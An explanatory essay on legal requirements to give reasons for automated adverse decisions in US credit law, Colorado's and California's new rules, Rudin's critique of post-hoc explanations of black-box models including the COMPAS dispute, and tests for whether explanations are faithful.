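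Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, addressed some creditors' practice of treating the reasons listed on the sample forms as the only ones they needed to consider, although newer models used data that the lists were not written to cover. In one of the circular's examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. The creditor would probably not comply by ticking "insufficient income", even if people in that profession tend to earn less. In another, a creditor lowers someone's credit limit because of where they shop or what they buy. Citing "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the creditor would need to identify the purchases or businesses that counted against the customer.

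### What the withdrawal changed

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The circulars were policy statements that explained how the agency read the law but imposed no obligations of their own on creditors. The ECOA, Regulation B, the official commentary and Appendix C remained in place.

Most of what the circulars said follows from those texts. Section 1002.9 contains no exception for creditors that do not understand their own models, so opacity is still not an excuse. Circular 2023-03's objection to choosing the nearest reason on a form comes directly from Appendix C. Losing the examples about professions and shopping matters more, because a creditor can now more easily argue that a broad phrase such as "purchasing history" is specific enough.

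Section 1002.9 and its commentary contain no equivalent of the caution about validating post-hoc explanations. A creditor that sends inaccurate reasons breaks the rule whatever method it used to find them, but failing to test the method is not in itself a breach. A creditor that never validates its explanations may therefore be in breach without it or anyone else knowing. Testing could still help a creditor in a dispute, because Regulation B excuses certain inadvertent errors only if the creditor had procedures reasonably adapted to avoid them. A creditor that had never compared its explanations with its model would struggle to show that it had such procedures.

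The amendments to Regulation B that the CFPB proposed in November 2025 would leave the content of adverse action notices unchanged. They deal with neutral policies that disadvantage a protected group, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged borrowers. CustomsMobile's copy of Appendix C, last checked for updates on 24 August 2026, still contained the warning against ticking the closest reason.

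### Colorado extends reasons beyond credit

On 14 May 2026 Colorado's governor signed Senate Bill 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027 and replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. According to a summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), it covers decisions about education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care and essential public services. If an automated system materially influences such a decision and the outcome is adverse, the deployer must, within 30 days, send the person a plain-language description of the system's role.

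The summary does not mention reasons. The requirement to give them comes from the state attorney general, whom the act instructs to write rules clarifying the disclosure. The first full draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, appeared in August 2026 and borrowed heavily from federal credit law. The draft's Rule 6.4(B) required the disclosure to give the principal reasons for the outcome accurately and specifically. As in Regulation B, the deployer could not merely cite its internal standards and had to name any factor that led to automatic denial.

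The draft did not require much specificity. It accepted "credit score and length of employment" as a sufficient statement of reasons, and even "health condition information". A person refused insurance on the second ground would learn that their health had counted against them, but not which condition or record was responsible, so they would struggle to find an error in their medical file.

In other respects the draft asked for more than Regulation B. If a principal reason rested on an inference about the person, the deployer had to identify the inference and the data behind it. For example, if an employer rejected a job applicant because software inferred their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location, the employer would have to disclose the inference and both sources. If the reason was a score, the deployer had to disclose the score and the underlying data. In one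 of the draft's examples, a landlord demands a larger deposit because a tenant scored 82 out of 100 for the risk of property damage, based on rental history and credit score. If information was missing, the deployer had to state what else it would need.

These requirements give people more to challenge. A tenant who learns of the score of 82 can dispute the rental history or question whether a credit score predicts damage to a flat. The tenant still would not learn how much each factor contributed or what score would have led to a smaller deposit.

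Many refused borrowers would not have received these additional details. Under Rule 6.7 of the August draft, a creditor that sends the notice required by the ECOA does not have to write a second statement of reasons if it adds information about the system and the person's rights under Colorado law. In the draft's examples, a bank that refuses a personal loan can rely on its federal notice. A bank that uses an automated system to send a customer's debt to collectors, without sending an ECOA notice, has to give a fuller explanation, disclosing its inference about how likely the customer is to repay and the data that led to it.

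The same exception could have left some job applicants with no reasons. In another example, an employer's system uses consumer reports to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview, and the employer sends FCRA notices to the other 77. The draft treated those notices as sufficient once the employer had added the same information about the system and the applicants' rights. But the FCRA requires employers to identify the company that supplied the report and explain how to dispute it, not to state why they rejected someone. An employer that used no consumer report would have had to give the 77 applicants its principal reasons.

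### When the vendor cannot supply the reasons

Many employers, landlords and insurers buy their systems and cannot see how they work, but the August draft still required these deployers to explain the systems' influence on decisions. Under Rule 6.4(B)(12), a deployer "does not comply" if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence on an adverse outcome. Under Rule 6.4(B)(11), the same is true if it cannot explain how the system used the person's data. Neither rule made an exception for deployers whose vendors refuse to help. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, concluded that Colorado employers could not use a tool for employment decisions if its vendor could not produce the principal reasons behind an individual output.

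The structure of the draft supports that reading. Rule 6.4(A) required a deployer to provide additional details on request, such as the system's version number and the sources of its data, but only "to the extent" that the developer had supplied the information the deployer needed. The draft included no such qualification for the reasons.

Developers had a weaker duty. Under Rule 5.2, they "should" give deployers instructions, "as appropriate", for determining the primary factors behind an output. A deployer could therefore break the law because its vendor had left out instructions that the rules only recommended. Its best protection would be a purchase contract requiring the vendor to provide reasons for each output. Large employers may be able to negotiate such a term, but a small landlord probably has to accept whatever the vendor offers.

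The act does not require deployers to disclose trade secrets, but a deployer that withholds information on this ground must tell the person. This helps a deployer that knows the reasons and has a legal basis for withholding some of them. It does not clearly help a deployer that never received the reasons, because the draft tested whether the deployer could explain the outcome. Developers could also withhold trade secrets, but Rule 5.3 still required them to provide enough information to meet their statutory duties, in a form that did not reveal the secret. A list of the factors that counted against each person might be such a form, since it need not disclose the model's formula.

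Like Regulation B, Rule 6.4 required accuracy but did not specify a method or require a test. A vendor could have supplied the four inputs with the largest SHAP scores and labeled them principal reasons. If those reasons misdescribed what the model did, the deployer would have broken the rule, but nothing in it would have prompted the deployer to check.

### Objections and the adopted rules

Business groups mostly objected to the scope of the draft and the time they had to prepare. In September, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complained in its *Comment on Colorado ADMT* that the draft defined automated systems and material influence more broadly than California does. The American Financial Services Association, a lenders' group, noted in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) that the draft did follow California on the deadlines for responding to consumers'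 requests.

The attorney general issued a revised interim draft on 6 October. It required deployers to name their sources of personal data, including individual data brokers, and to give people who asked for their data the system's final score, ranking or prediction about them. The Chamber opposed both requirements in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), arguing that deployers should disclose only categories of sources and that competitors or fraudsters could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. The concern about scores has some merit, but scores are useful for checking explanations for the same reason. The Vienna expert in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case had asked for other people's scores for that purpose.

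The Chamber also asked the attorney general to confirm that the act does not cover systems that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as simple cutoffs. The two-flag rule would then fall outside the act. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* already excludes some simple tools, including spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. The exemption the Chamber requested would spare the deployers that could most easily explain their decisions completely. It would also give deployers a reason to prefer simple rules, but a person refused by a simple rule needs to know the grounds as much as anyone else.

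The Electronic Privacy Information Center and two other consumer groups called the proposals a positive step in October but warned that deployers could use several provisions to evade responsibility. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, criticised the interim draft more specifically in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*. Thornhill asked for reasons specific to the decision, and for deployers to separate the factors behind a system's output from their own reasons for acting on it. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because its records show four months of relevant experience and it requires twelve. If the employer discloses only that it considered "employment information", the applicant has nothing to investigate. With the two figures, the applicant can check whether the record is right and whether the employer counted the right jobs.

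According to a recruiting newsletter by Staney (2026), *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, but they were not yet final in early December. A court order in a challenge by the AI company xAI has also paused enforcement until two weeks after the judge rules. The attorney general revised the text between August and November. The August provisions on principal reasons and vendors therefore show what the drafters intended, but deployers need to check the adopted wording.

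Staney quotes an adopted Colorado provision that affects who receives an explanation. If a system produces a score, ranking or recommendation about a person and the employer reviews it before or during the decision, that output is presumed to have materially influenced the outcome. The employer can rebut this with evidence, for instance that the person deciding had independently analysed substantial other information. The employer would thus bear a burden of proof that may fall on the rejected applicant under the GDPR.

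### California's right of access

California's regulations on automated decisions under the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) also apply from 1 January 2027. They resemble the GDPR's right of access more than a credit notice, because people have to ask for the information. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. The last entry for Colorado below also includes the reasons required by the August draft.

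| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Which organisations | Deployers of any size, including non-profits, with some exemptions | Businesses that meet a CCPA threshold, such as about $28 million in annual revenue or data on 100,000 people or households |
| How much the system must contribute | It materially influences the decision | It replaces human decision-making |
| Which outcomes | Refusal, termination, a material reduction or materially worse terms | Provision or denial of a service |
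| When the person is informed | Within 30 days of an adverse outcome | On request |
| What the person learns | The decision, the system's role and the principal reasons | The system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used that output |

In California, human involvement takes a decision outside the regulations if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. In the earlier example, an employer's software ranks 200 applicants. If a manager invites the top ten and never looks at the others, the applicant in 140th place can probably use the right of access, because no person considered their application. If the manager reads all 200 files alongside the ranking, California gives that applicant no right to an explanation. In Colorado, the employer would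 still have to rebut the presumption that the ranking mattered.

Where California's right applies, it can give a person more information about how the system works than a list of principal reasons would. The business must explain how the system processed the person's data to produce its output, including the parameters and the output itself. An applicant might learn that the software gave them 41 points and considered experience, a test score and gaps in employment. But unless the business also explains which of these lowered the score, the applicant may understand the system better than someone in Colorado would and still not know why they ranked 140th.

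Neither state's rules change much for people refused credit. Colorado's August draft accepted the ECOA notice as the statement of reasons, and the CCPA exempts most of the personal information that lenders handle under federal financial privacy and credit reporting laws. Refused borrowers in both states will mainly rely on Regulation B, which requires accurate reasons but usually no more than four.

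## Why does Rudin reject explanations of black boxes for high-stakes decisions?

Deployers of black-box models usually use post-hoc explanations to try to meet their European or American duty to explain. Cynthia Rudin argued several years before the European ruling that nobody should rely on such explanations for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin presented a first version of the paper, *Please Stop Explaining Black Box Models for High Stakes Decisions*, at a workshop of the 2018 NeurIPS machine-learning conference and posted it as a preprint. She published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, with "and use interpretable models instead" added to the title. In it, she expanded a side note about human error into a full objection and included a new appendix on counterfactual explanations.

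Both versions contain Rudin's remark that the GDPR leaves open whether an explanation must be accurate, complete or faithful. The 2019 conclusion warns that unsatisfactory explanations could undermine even a strong right to explanation, because the law had not defined an adequate one. The Court of Justice's ruling has since given Rudin's objections more legal weight, because a deployer whose explanations cannot be faithful now risks breaking the law. (Rudin also argues that interpretable models usually predict as well as black boxes, but the objections to explanations can be judged separately.)

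### Explanations that agree with the model most of the time

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. If the surrogate matched the black box perfectly, the lender could make its decisions with the surrogate and discard the black box. An imperfect surrogate must be wrong for some applicants.

Rudin argues that explanations that agree with a black box 90% of the time are wrong 10% of the time, so people can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

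The lender is in a better position than this suggests, because it has both outputs for every applicant. If it refuses 1,000 people and its surrogate would have refused only 900 of them, it can identify the other 100 and withhold their explanations. The bigger problem is that the surrogate may have refused the 900 for reasons that played no part in the black box's output. With 90% agreement, anywhere from 100 to 1,000 of the explanations could therefore be false.

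Rudin's step from distrusting the explanations to distrusting the black box is also questionable, because a long record of correct predictions can be a good reason to trust a model that nobody can explain. But a refused applicant cannot learn from that record why the model refused them, so it does not help a deployer that has to give reasons.

Leonelli (2026) argues in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* that someone who contests a decision by challenging a LIME or SHAP explanation is challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model itself. An applicant who proves that the stated reason is wrong may have shown only that the explanation method failed, and the lender could correct the notice without changing its decision.

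Rudin suggests that developers could at least call these outputs summaries of predictions, or trends, rather than explanations. "Applicants with late payments are usually refused" would then be an honest description of a pattern. But it would not satisfy the European or the American rule, since both require an account of how the decider reached a particular result.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

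An explanation can match a model's predictions without describing how the model makes them. Rudin's main example is a surrogate model that attributes predictions of re-arrest to race, although the original model uses only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. This explanation would wrongly imply that the original model uses race. The same correlations could also hide the use of race, because a surrogate built on age and criminal history might closely match a model that did use race.

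Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made the first of these mistakes in its 2016 investigation of COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The investigation used records from Broward County, Florida. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes a logistic regression, a formula that estimated the odds of a medium or high score from a defendant's race, age group, sex, prior offences, current charge and later reoffending. Among 6,172 defendants, black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to receive such a score after adjustment for the other factors. ProPublica's main article, *Machine Bias*, describes this as a test that "isolated the effect of race", but also reports that race is not one of the 137 questions behind the scores.

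Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) argued against this analysis in detail in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*. They tried to reconstruct COMPAS from public data and found that its scores seem to fall with age, most steeply among the youngest defendants. In their reconstruction, age lowers the raw score for violent reoffending by about 0.92 points between 18 and 24, and by 1.12 points over the next twenty years. ProPublica's regression treated everyone under 25 as the same age. If the black defendants in that group were younger on average than the white ones, some of the effect of age would have appeared as an effect of race.

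Rudin and her co-authors then subtracted the estimated effect of age and tried to predict what remained of each score. Adding race hardly improved the predictions. For the general reoffending score, it reduced the typical error of their best method only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are taken into account.

This conclusion is itself an approximate account of a black box, and Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that only the designers of COMPAS could confirm it. Rudin and colleagues had none of the answers to COMPAS's questions about work, education and drug use, which they expected to be correlated with race. Their analysis is stronger evidence that ProPublica had not established how COMPAS works than it is of how COMPAS works.

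How much this weakens ProPublica's analysis depends on what the regression was for. In a reply to Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, ProPublica wrote that it was trying to identify a possible relationship between race and the scores. A regression can measure such a relationship without reproducing the model's calculation, although it still has to adjust for age properly. The regression could not support the stronger claim that it "isolated the effect of race".

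ProPublica's best-known finding does not depend on the regression. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of the black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants. These are counts of mistakes, so they hold however COMPAS calculates its scores, but they cannot show what caused the difference. Rudin and colleagues found that a simple model using only age was as unfair as COMPAS by the same measure.

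Rudin suggested that criminologists might already have identified the problem with the surrogate. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp criticised ProPublica's statistics in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, but the five concerns they list do not include this problem. They objected, for example, that ProPublica had tested the scores on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed them for people on probation or parole.

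The dispute also exposed a problem with Northpointe's explanation of its model. The company's guide for practitioners prints a formula that multiplies age by a fixed weight, which would produce a straight line instead of a bent one. According to *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020), Northpointe answered that the guide was an informal description and that mathematical transformations of the inputs were beyond its scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker replied that practitioners and reporters could easily take a printed equation literally, as they had done themselves. If their reconstruction is right, the guide gave a different calculation rather than a less detailed version of the real one. Readers had no simple way to notice this because the real formula was secret.

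### Partial statements can be exactly true

The argument that a perfect explanation would make the black box unnecessary applies only to explanations that imitate the whole model. A counterfactual explanation, such as "With no late payments and no high debt, we would have approved you", describes the model's output for one altered version of the applicant's file. The lender can run that version through the model, and if the output is an approval, the explanation is exactly true, however complicated the model is. The lender still needs the model to decide other applications.

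A surrogate g imitates the model f perfectly only if g(x) = f(x) for every possible file x, and then f is redundant. A counterfactual is correct if f(x′) = approval for just one file x′. It can still be false if the lender finds x′ with a surrogate and never tests it on f, but running f once on x′ would reveal the mistake.

This answers Rudin's first objection for statements of this kind, but such statements can be exactly true only because they cover so little. A model with 30 inputs offers 30 ways to change one input, 435 ways to change two and 4,060 ways to change three, before considering the size of each change. Many of these changes might have led to approval. A lender that truthfully reports one of them leaves out all the others, so the remaining question is whether the explanation is complete.

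In an appendix, Rudin also doubts that counterfactuals are enough for high-stakes decisions. A counterfactual describes a change that is sufficient to reverse a decision but not necessary. For example, a loan applicant might qualify by reducing their debt by $5,000 and increasing their savings by 50%, or by finding a job that pays $500 more a week. The lender should tell the applicant about whichever option is easier for them, but does not know which that is. Asking the applicant would not fully solve the problem, because people often cannot say in advance how hard a change will be.

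This is a good objection to counterfactuals as advice on how to reapply, but it does not show that they misdescribe the model. Applicants who want to contest a refusal face a related problem. They need the counterfactual that corrects a mistake in their file, but the lender does not know which entry is wrong. A program that searches for the smallest change might return higher savings when the problem is a debt that belongs to someone else.

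An interpretable model would let applicants read the rule and work out for themselves what each correction would do, though it would give the lender no more information about them. A lender with a black box could offer part of this benefit by rerunning the model on any corrected file an applicant submits. The applicant would then learn the exact effect of that correction, but not the effects of changes they hadn't thought to try.

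An interpretable model does not guarantee a complete notice either. In another appendix, Rudin recommends rules made of alternative grounds, each sufficient for a refusal. Under her example rule, a lender refuses a loan if the applicant has a short credit history and at least one bad past account, or at least four bad past accounts, or a recent missed payment and a high share of accounts in arrears. She writes that even if the rule contained hundreds of grounds, the lender would need to show the applicant only one that applied, because it would justify the refusal regardless of the rest of the applicant's file.

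The two-flag lending rule has this form, so the incomplete notice that mentions only late payments follows Rudin's method. With an interpretable rule, the lender can easily find and list every ground that applies, but it might not do so unless the law requires it.

### What a list of factors leaves out

Rudin's second objection is that explanations can omit so much that they no longer make sense. A saliency map, for example, highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output. For a photograph of a husky, the map of the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks almost the same as the map of the evidence for "flute". Someone who saw only the first map might conclude that the model had recognised the dog, but the highlighted area shows only where the model found its evidence, not how it used it. Rudin adds that researchers tend to publish maps only for images that the model labelled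 correctly, which gives readers too much confidence in both the maps and the model.

Credit notices can have the same gap as the saliency map of the husky. US rules allow a creditor to give only "number of credit accounts" as a reason, which identifies the information that mattered but not what the model did with it.

This objection applies to some post-hoc explanations more than others. SHAP scores show whether a factor raised or lowered the output, although they can hide how factors work together, as they do for the two-flag rule. A tested counterfactual shows how a particular combination of changes would have affected the output. Rudin's example is a good reason to demand more than a list of factors, but a weaker one to reject explanations of black boxes altogether.

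### Facts outside the data

Rudin's third objection concerns people who have to combine a model's output with other information. COMPAS does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime, so the judge has to consider it separately. Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin and colleagues give the example of a defendant who has joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who does not know how many points the defendant received for age or criminal record cannot tell how much weight to give the treatment relative to those factors. The judge can ignore the score and rely on personal judgment, or more or less adopt it, in which case a score that was supposed to be advisory effectively determines the decision.

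In a case ProPublica reported, Paul Zilly had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin, and the prosecution and defence agreed on a year in county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS had rated Zilly a high risk for future violence, rejected the agreement and imposed two years in state prison. Zilly objected that the score ignored his efforts to give up drugs and be more available for his son. After the tool's creator testified that he didn't like the idea of COMPAS being the only evidence for a decision, the judge reduced the sentence to 18 months and said he would probably have imposed that without the score. The case shows that a score can add months to a sentence, but not that the judge would have handled an interpretable score any better.

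With an interpretable score, the judge could at least have seen what was counted. Rudin prints one that gives a point for two or more prior arrests, another for five or more, another for a prior arrest under a local ordinance, and another for being 18 to 24 on release. It subtracts a point for being 40 or older. A total of one point means a 50% risk of re-arrest within three years, and two points mean 73.1%. A judge can see that the table omits drug treatment, so giving credit for it would not count the same fact twice. The judge can also see how much one point matters. But the table does not show whether treatment should cancel a point, so the judge still has to decide that without help from the data. Rudin and colleagues accept that a person must make this judgment and suggest limits on it, such as allowing outside facts to lower the estimated risk but never to raise it.

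A loan officer may face the same problem with an applicant whose late payments date from a stay in hospital. To allow for this fairly, the officer needs to know how much those payments lowered the score. If the lender can rerun the model without them, it can find out exactly, even with a black box. The objection is stronger when a vendor keeps the model secret and will not rerun it, or when the officer relies on an unfaithful explanation and allows for the wrong amount.

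### Typing errors

The fourth objection is that complicated models, with separate explanations added to them, give people more opportunities to make mistakes. Rudin counts more than 130 factors in COMPAS, many of which staff enter by hand. If staff get 1% of entries wrong and the errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

The figure is much lower if most of those entries do not affect the risk score. *Official Response to Science Advances*, published by equivant (Northpointe's newer trading name), states that the COMPAS risk assessment has only six inputs and that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs. Rudin and colleagues later accepted that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137. The two counts may be compatible, because the published formula adds up a few subscales, each combining several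 answers. Typing errors occur in individual answers, so 26 is the more relevant number. At the same error rate, about 23% of these scores would be based on at least one mistake.

That is still a lot of people, and some mistakes have serious consequences. Rudin reports receiving emails from people who said they were denied parole because their scores were miscalculated. Mistakes also happen with interpretable models. In California, someone using a very simple, transparent scoring system entered a figure for a defendant's criminal history that was far too low. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before the trial. Rudin and colleagues, who describe this case, argue that errors are harder to find in a complicated model than in a simple one. That is plausible, but nobody found this error in time.

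A person who can see the data in their file can find a wrong entry whether or not the model is interpretable. Interpretability matters when they have to show that the error affected the result. They can recalculate the score themselves if the model is a short points table, but they need the deployer to rerun a black box.

Another of Rudin's appendices treats complexity and secrecy as different reasons why a model is a black box. Rudin and her co-authors found evidence that COMPAS is a fairly simple model that its owner keeps secret. If so, publishing the formula would do much to answer the third and fourth objections to COMPAS, without the need for a different model. Publishing the formula would help much less for a model that is too complicated to follow.

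### Published replies

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning but argues that they are still useful. Scientists learn from idealised models that are literally false, and patients rely on doctors whose explanations may not match how they reached a diagnosis. The article cites a 2024 study in which radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when the AI system's output came with a saliency map. With the map, they were better at following the system when it was right and overruling it when it was wrong.

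This is a serious reply for medicine, where the aim is a better diagnosis and the doctor can examine the X-ray independently. But a refused applicant may have no evidence about the model except the notice. An explanation method can also improve decisions on average while giving false reasons for some of them, and a legal duty to explain concerns the individual decision.

Hatherley and colleagues also ask why critics hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard than human explanations. In US credit law, at least, the standard is the same, because lenders must give the real reasons for refusing a loan whether a loan officer or a model made the decision.

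A footnote in the same article gives the example of a manager who rejects a proposal, citing a lack of money, when the real worry is how the change would affect the manager's own role. The stated reason may be a good justification, but finding the money would not change the decision. Similarly, an applicant who receives a legally required explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may act on it and fix something that had no effect on the decision.

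Leonelli shares Rudin's criticism of post-hoc explanations but thinks that large language models have made her solution of using interpretable models outdated, because an organisation cannot replace a language model with a decision tree. This objection is fair for systems that interpret letters, medical reports or other free text, but less persuasive for a credit model whose inputs are already numbers in a table. Rudin treats images, speech and some language tasks as the main areas where complex models have a clear advantage.

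Leonelli proposes a compromise for benefit claims and similar decisions. A language model would extract facts from a claimant's documents and pass them to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts had specified in advance. The network would do the reasoning, so a claimant could inspect and challenge each step. A language model would then put the result into ordinary language.

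This would make the middle of the process interpretable but leave a black box at each end. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into the network's variables is an unsolved problem. If the language model misread a payslip, the network would reason correctly from the wrong income. A language model would also write the letter the claimant receives, which might not match the reasoning the network had recorded, a risk Rudin would recognise. Someone would have to compare the letter with that record to catch a mismatch.

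## How can anyone measure whether an explanation is faithful?

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot measure faithfulness by reading explanations and judging how good they are, because an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. A reader who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, and other readers can only judge whether it sounds plausible.

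Explanations can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights would coincide with correct outputs, but the highlights would never show what the model had relied on. In the study that Hatherley and colleagues cite, radiologists were more accurate with saliency maps, which is evidence that the maps were useful but not that they were faithful.

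Jacovi and Goldberg want the same evidence for models that developers describe as inherently interpretable. Their example is attention, a set of weights inside many language models that seem to show how much each word counted. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) compared attention weights with LIME in *ERASER*, a collection of tests for models that read text. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, attention gave the more plausible explanation, agreeing better than LIME with the evidence that people had marked as relevant. But deleting the words that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence in its answer by 0.213 on average, compared with 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for words chosen at random. This suggests that LIME came closer to identifying what the model used.

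### Three tests on the two-flag rule

In most faithfulness tests, someone changes the inputs, reruns the model and compares the result with what the explanation implies. DeYoung and colleagues define two such tests for explanations that name certain inputs. Let f(x) be the model's output for the applicant's real file, with 1 for refusal and 0 for approval.

- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(file with only the named inputs kept). Lower is better, because the named inputs should be enough to produce the output.
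- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(file with the named inputs removed). Higher is better, because the output should change without them.

Removing an input means deleting words in a text, but in this lender's files it can mean changing a flag to "no". The notice that gives late payments as the only reason then has a sufficiency of 1 − 1 = 0, the best possible result, because late payments alone lead to refusal. Its comprehensiveness is also 1 − 1 = 0, the worst possible result, because the high debt still leads to refusal when the late payments are removed.

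| Stated reasons | Sufficiency (best 0) | Comprehensiveness (best 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 0 | 0 |
| Late payments and high debt | 0 | 1 |
| Renting | 1 | 0 |
| Late payments, high debt and renting | 0 | 1 |

An explanation that names both flags passes both tests. "You rent" fails both, although the surrogate model that produced it had a fidelity of 100%. Unlike SHAP scores, the tests can also distinguish this lender from the one that refuses only people with both flags. For that other lender, "late payments" would have a sufficiency of 1, because late payments alone were not enough for a refusal, and a comprehensiveness of 1, because clearing them would have led to approval.

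In the last row of the table, adding a false reason to the two real ones changes neither score. A notice that listed every input in the file would score just as well. The scores are therefore useful only for comparing explanations of limited length. DeYoung and colleagues set the limit at the average number of words that people had marked as evidence.

Infidelity, which Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, introduced, applies to explanations that give each input a score, as SHAP does:

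Infidelity = average of [φᵀI − (f(x) − f(x − I))]²

Here I is the change the tester makes to the file, and φᵀI is the effect the scores φ predict for that change. The rest of the formula compares that with the real effect, and lower results are better. Under the two-flag rule, removing either flag alone has no effect, and removing both lowers the output by 1. The table gives the infidelity of four explanations, depending on which changes the tester tries.

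| Scores for late payments and high debt | One flag at a time | Both flags together | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 (SHAP) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |

A tester who removes one flag at a time will find that the best explanation gives both flags a score of zero, as if neither had mattered. A tester who always removes both together will accept any pair of scores that adds up to 1, including the pair that ignores the debt. Yeh and colleagues prove more generally that several well-known methods, including Shapley values, are each optimal for some choice of changes. A vendor that chooses its own changes can therefore choose a test on which its method is certain to score best.

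*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that score inputs, describes a test that is even easier to pass. It checks only whether the scores add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the baseline output. Methods designed to produce scores that add up this way, such as SHAP, pass automatically. An explanation that gave renting a score of 1 and both flags 0 would also pass.

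### What the outputs cannot show

All of these tests compare outputs, so they give identical results for two models that always produce the same output. A lender that checks for late payments first, and stops if it finds any, makes the same decisions as one that always checks both flags, so "late payments" has a comprehensiveness of 0 for both lenders. Yet under US credit law, only the lender that stopped early may give late payments as its sole reason.

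Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests assume, without stating it, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. These two lenders show that the assumption can be false. Tests that delete inputs also tend to assume that each input contributes independently of the others. The two-flag rule violates that assumption too, because the effect of clearing one flag depends on the other flag.

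With a rule this short, someone can check whether the explanation is faithful by reading the lender's program, but this is impossible when the model is too complicated to follow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explanations of language models, concludes that researchers have to rely on proxies because they cannot observe the decision process directly, and that how to validate those proxies is still an open problem.

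### Why different tests pick different explanations

Using an artificial model with four inputs, Shanklin and colleagues prove that the proxies can conflict. They show that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are "rank-non-equivalent", meaning that there is a model and a case for which one test ranks explanation A above explanation B while the other ranks B above A.

One of their credit examples can show the same conflict. An applicant has a short credit history and high utilisation, meaning they use much of their available credit. Together these raise the risk score by 4, but neither has any effect without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever else is in the file. The total is 9.5, and the notice may give two reasons.

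| Reasons in the notice | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Short history and high utilisation | 5.5 | 4 |
| Missed payments and high utilisation | 6.5 | 7 |
| Missed payments and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 |

Missed payments and inquiries are the best pair of reasons on sufficiency. Missed payments and either high utilisation or short history are equally good, and best, on comprehensiveness. If the tester measures infidelity by changing one factor at a time, the best scores are 4 each for short history and utilisation, 3 for missed payments and 2.5 for inquiries, so the two leading reasons are short history and high utilisation. The three tests select three different notices, though each names only factors that counted against the applicant.

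Such conflicts also occur outside invented cases. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two faithfulness tests to explanations in ordinary language. On one set of questions, the tests gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin tosses. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across four language models. These figures don't apply to credit models, but they show that passing a single test can be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful.

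One response is to evaluate the tests themselves. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes "diagnosticity", the probability that a test favours the more faithful of two explanations. To estimate it, researchers need pairs in which they already know which explanation is more faithful, so the study paired explanations with random ones. A test that does no better than chance on these pairs is useless for a credit notice, but one that does better may still not help in choosing between the three notices in the table, because none of them is random.

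Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published tests in a common form to find out where they differ. Every test involves three choices: which altered files to compare with the real one, how to assess the model's response to each, and how to combine the assessments into one result. Comprehensiveness uses a single altered file and records how far the output falls. Infidelity uses many altered files and averages the squared errors of the predictions. Another test changes groups of inputs and calculates the correlation between predicted and actual effects.

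They conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement. An explanation must make a true claim about the model's behaviour, but a list of reasons does not specify that claim. Under the two-flag rule, "late payments" is true if it means that the late payments were enough for refusal, but false if it means that the refusal depended on them. More precise measurement would not resolve this, since both scores for that notice are already exact. Someone has to decide what the notice means and justify that reading by what the notice has to explain, which rules govern it and what purposes it serves.

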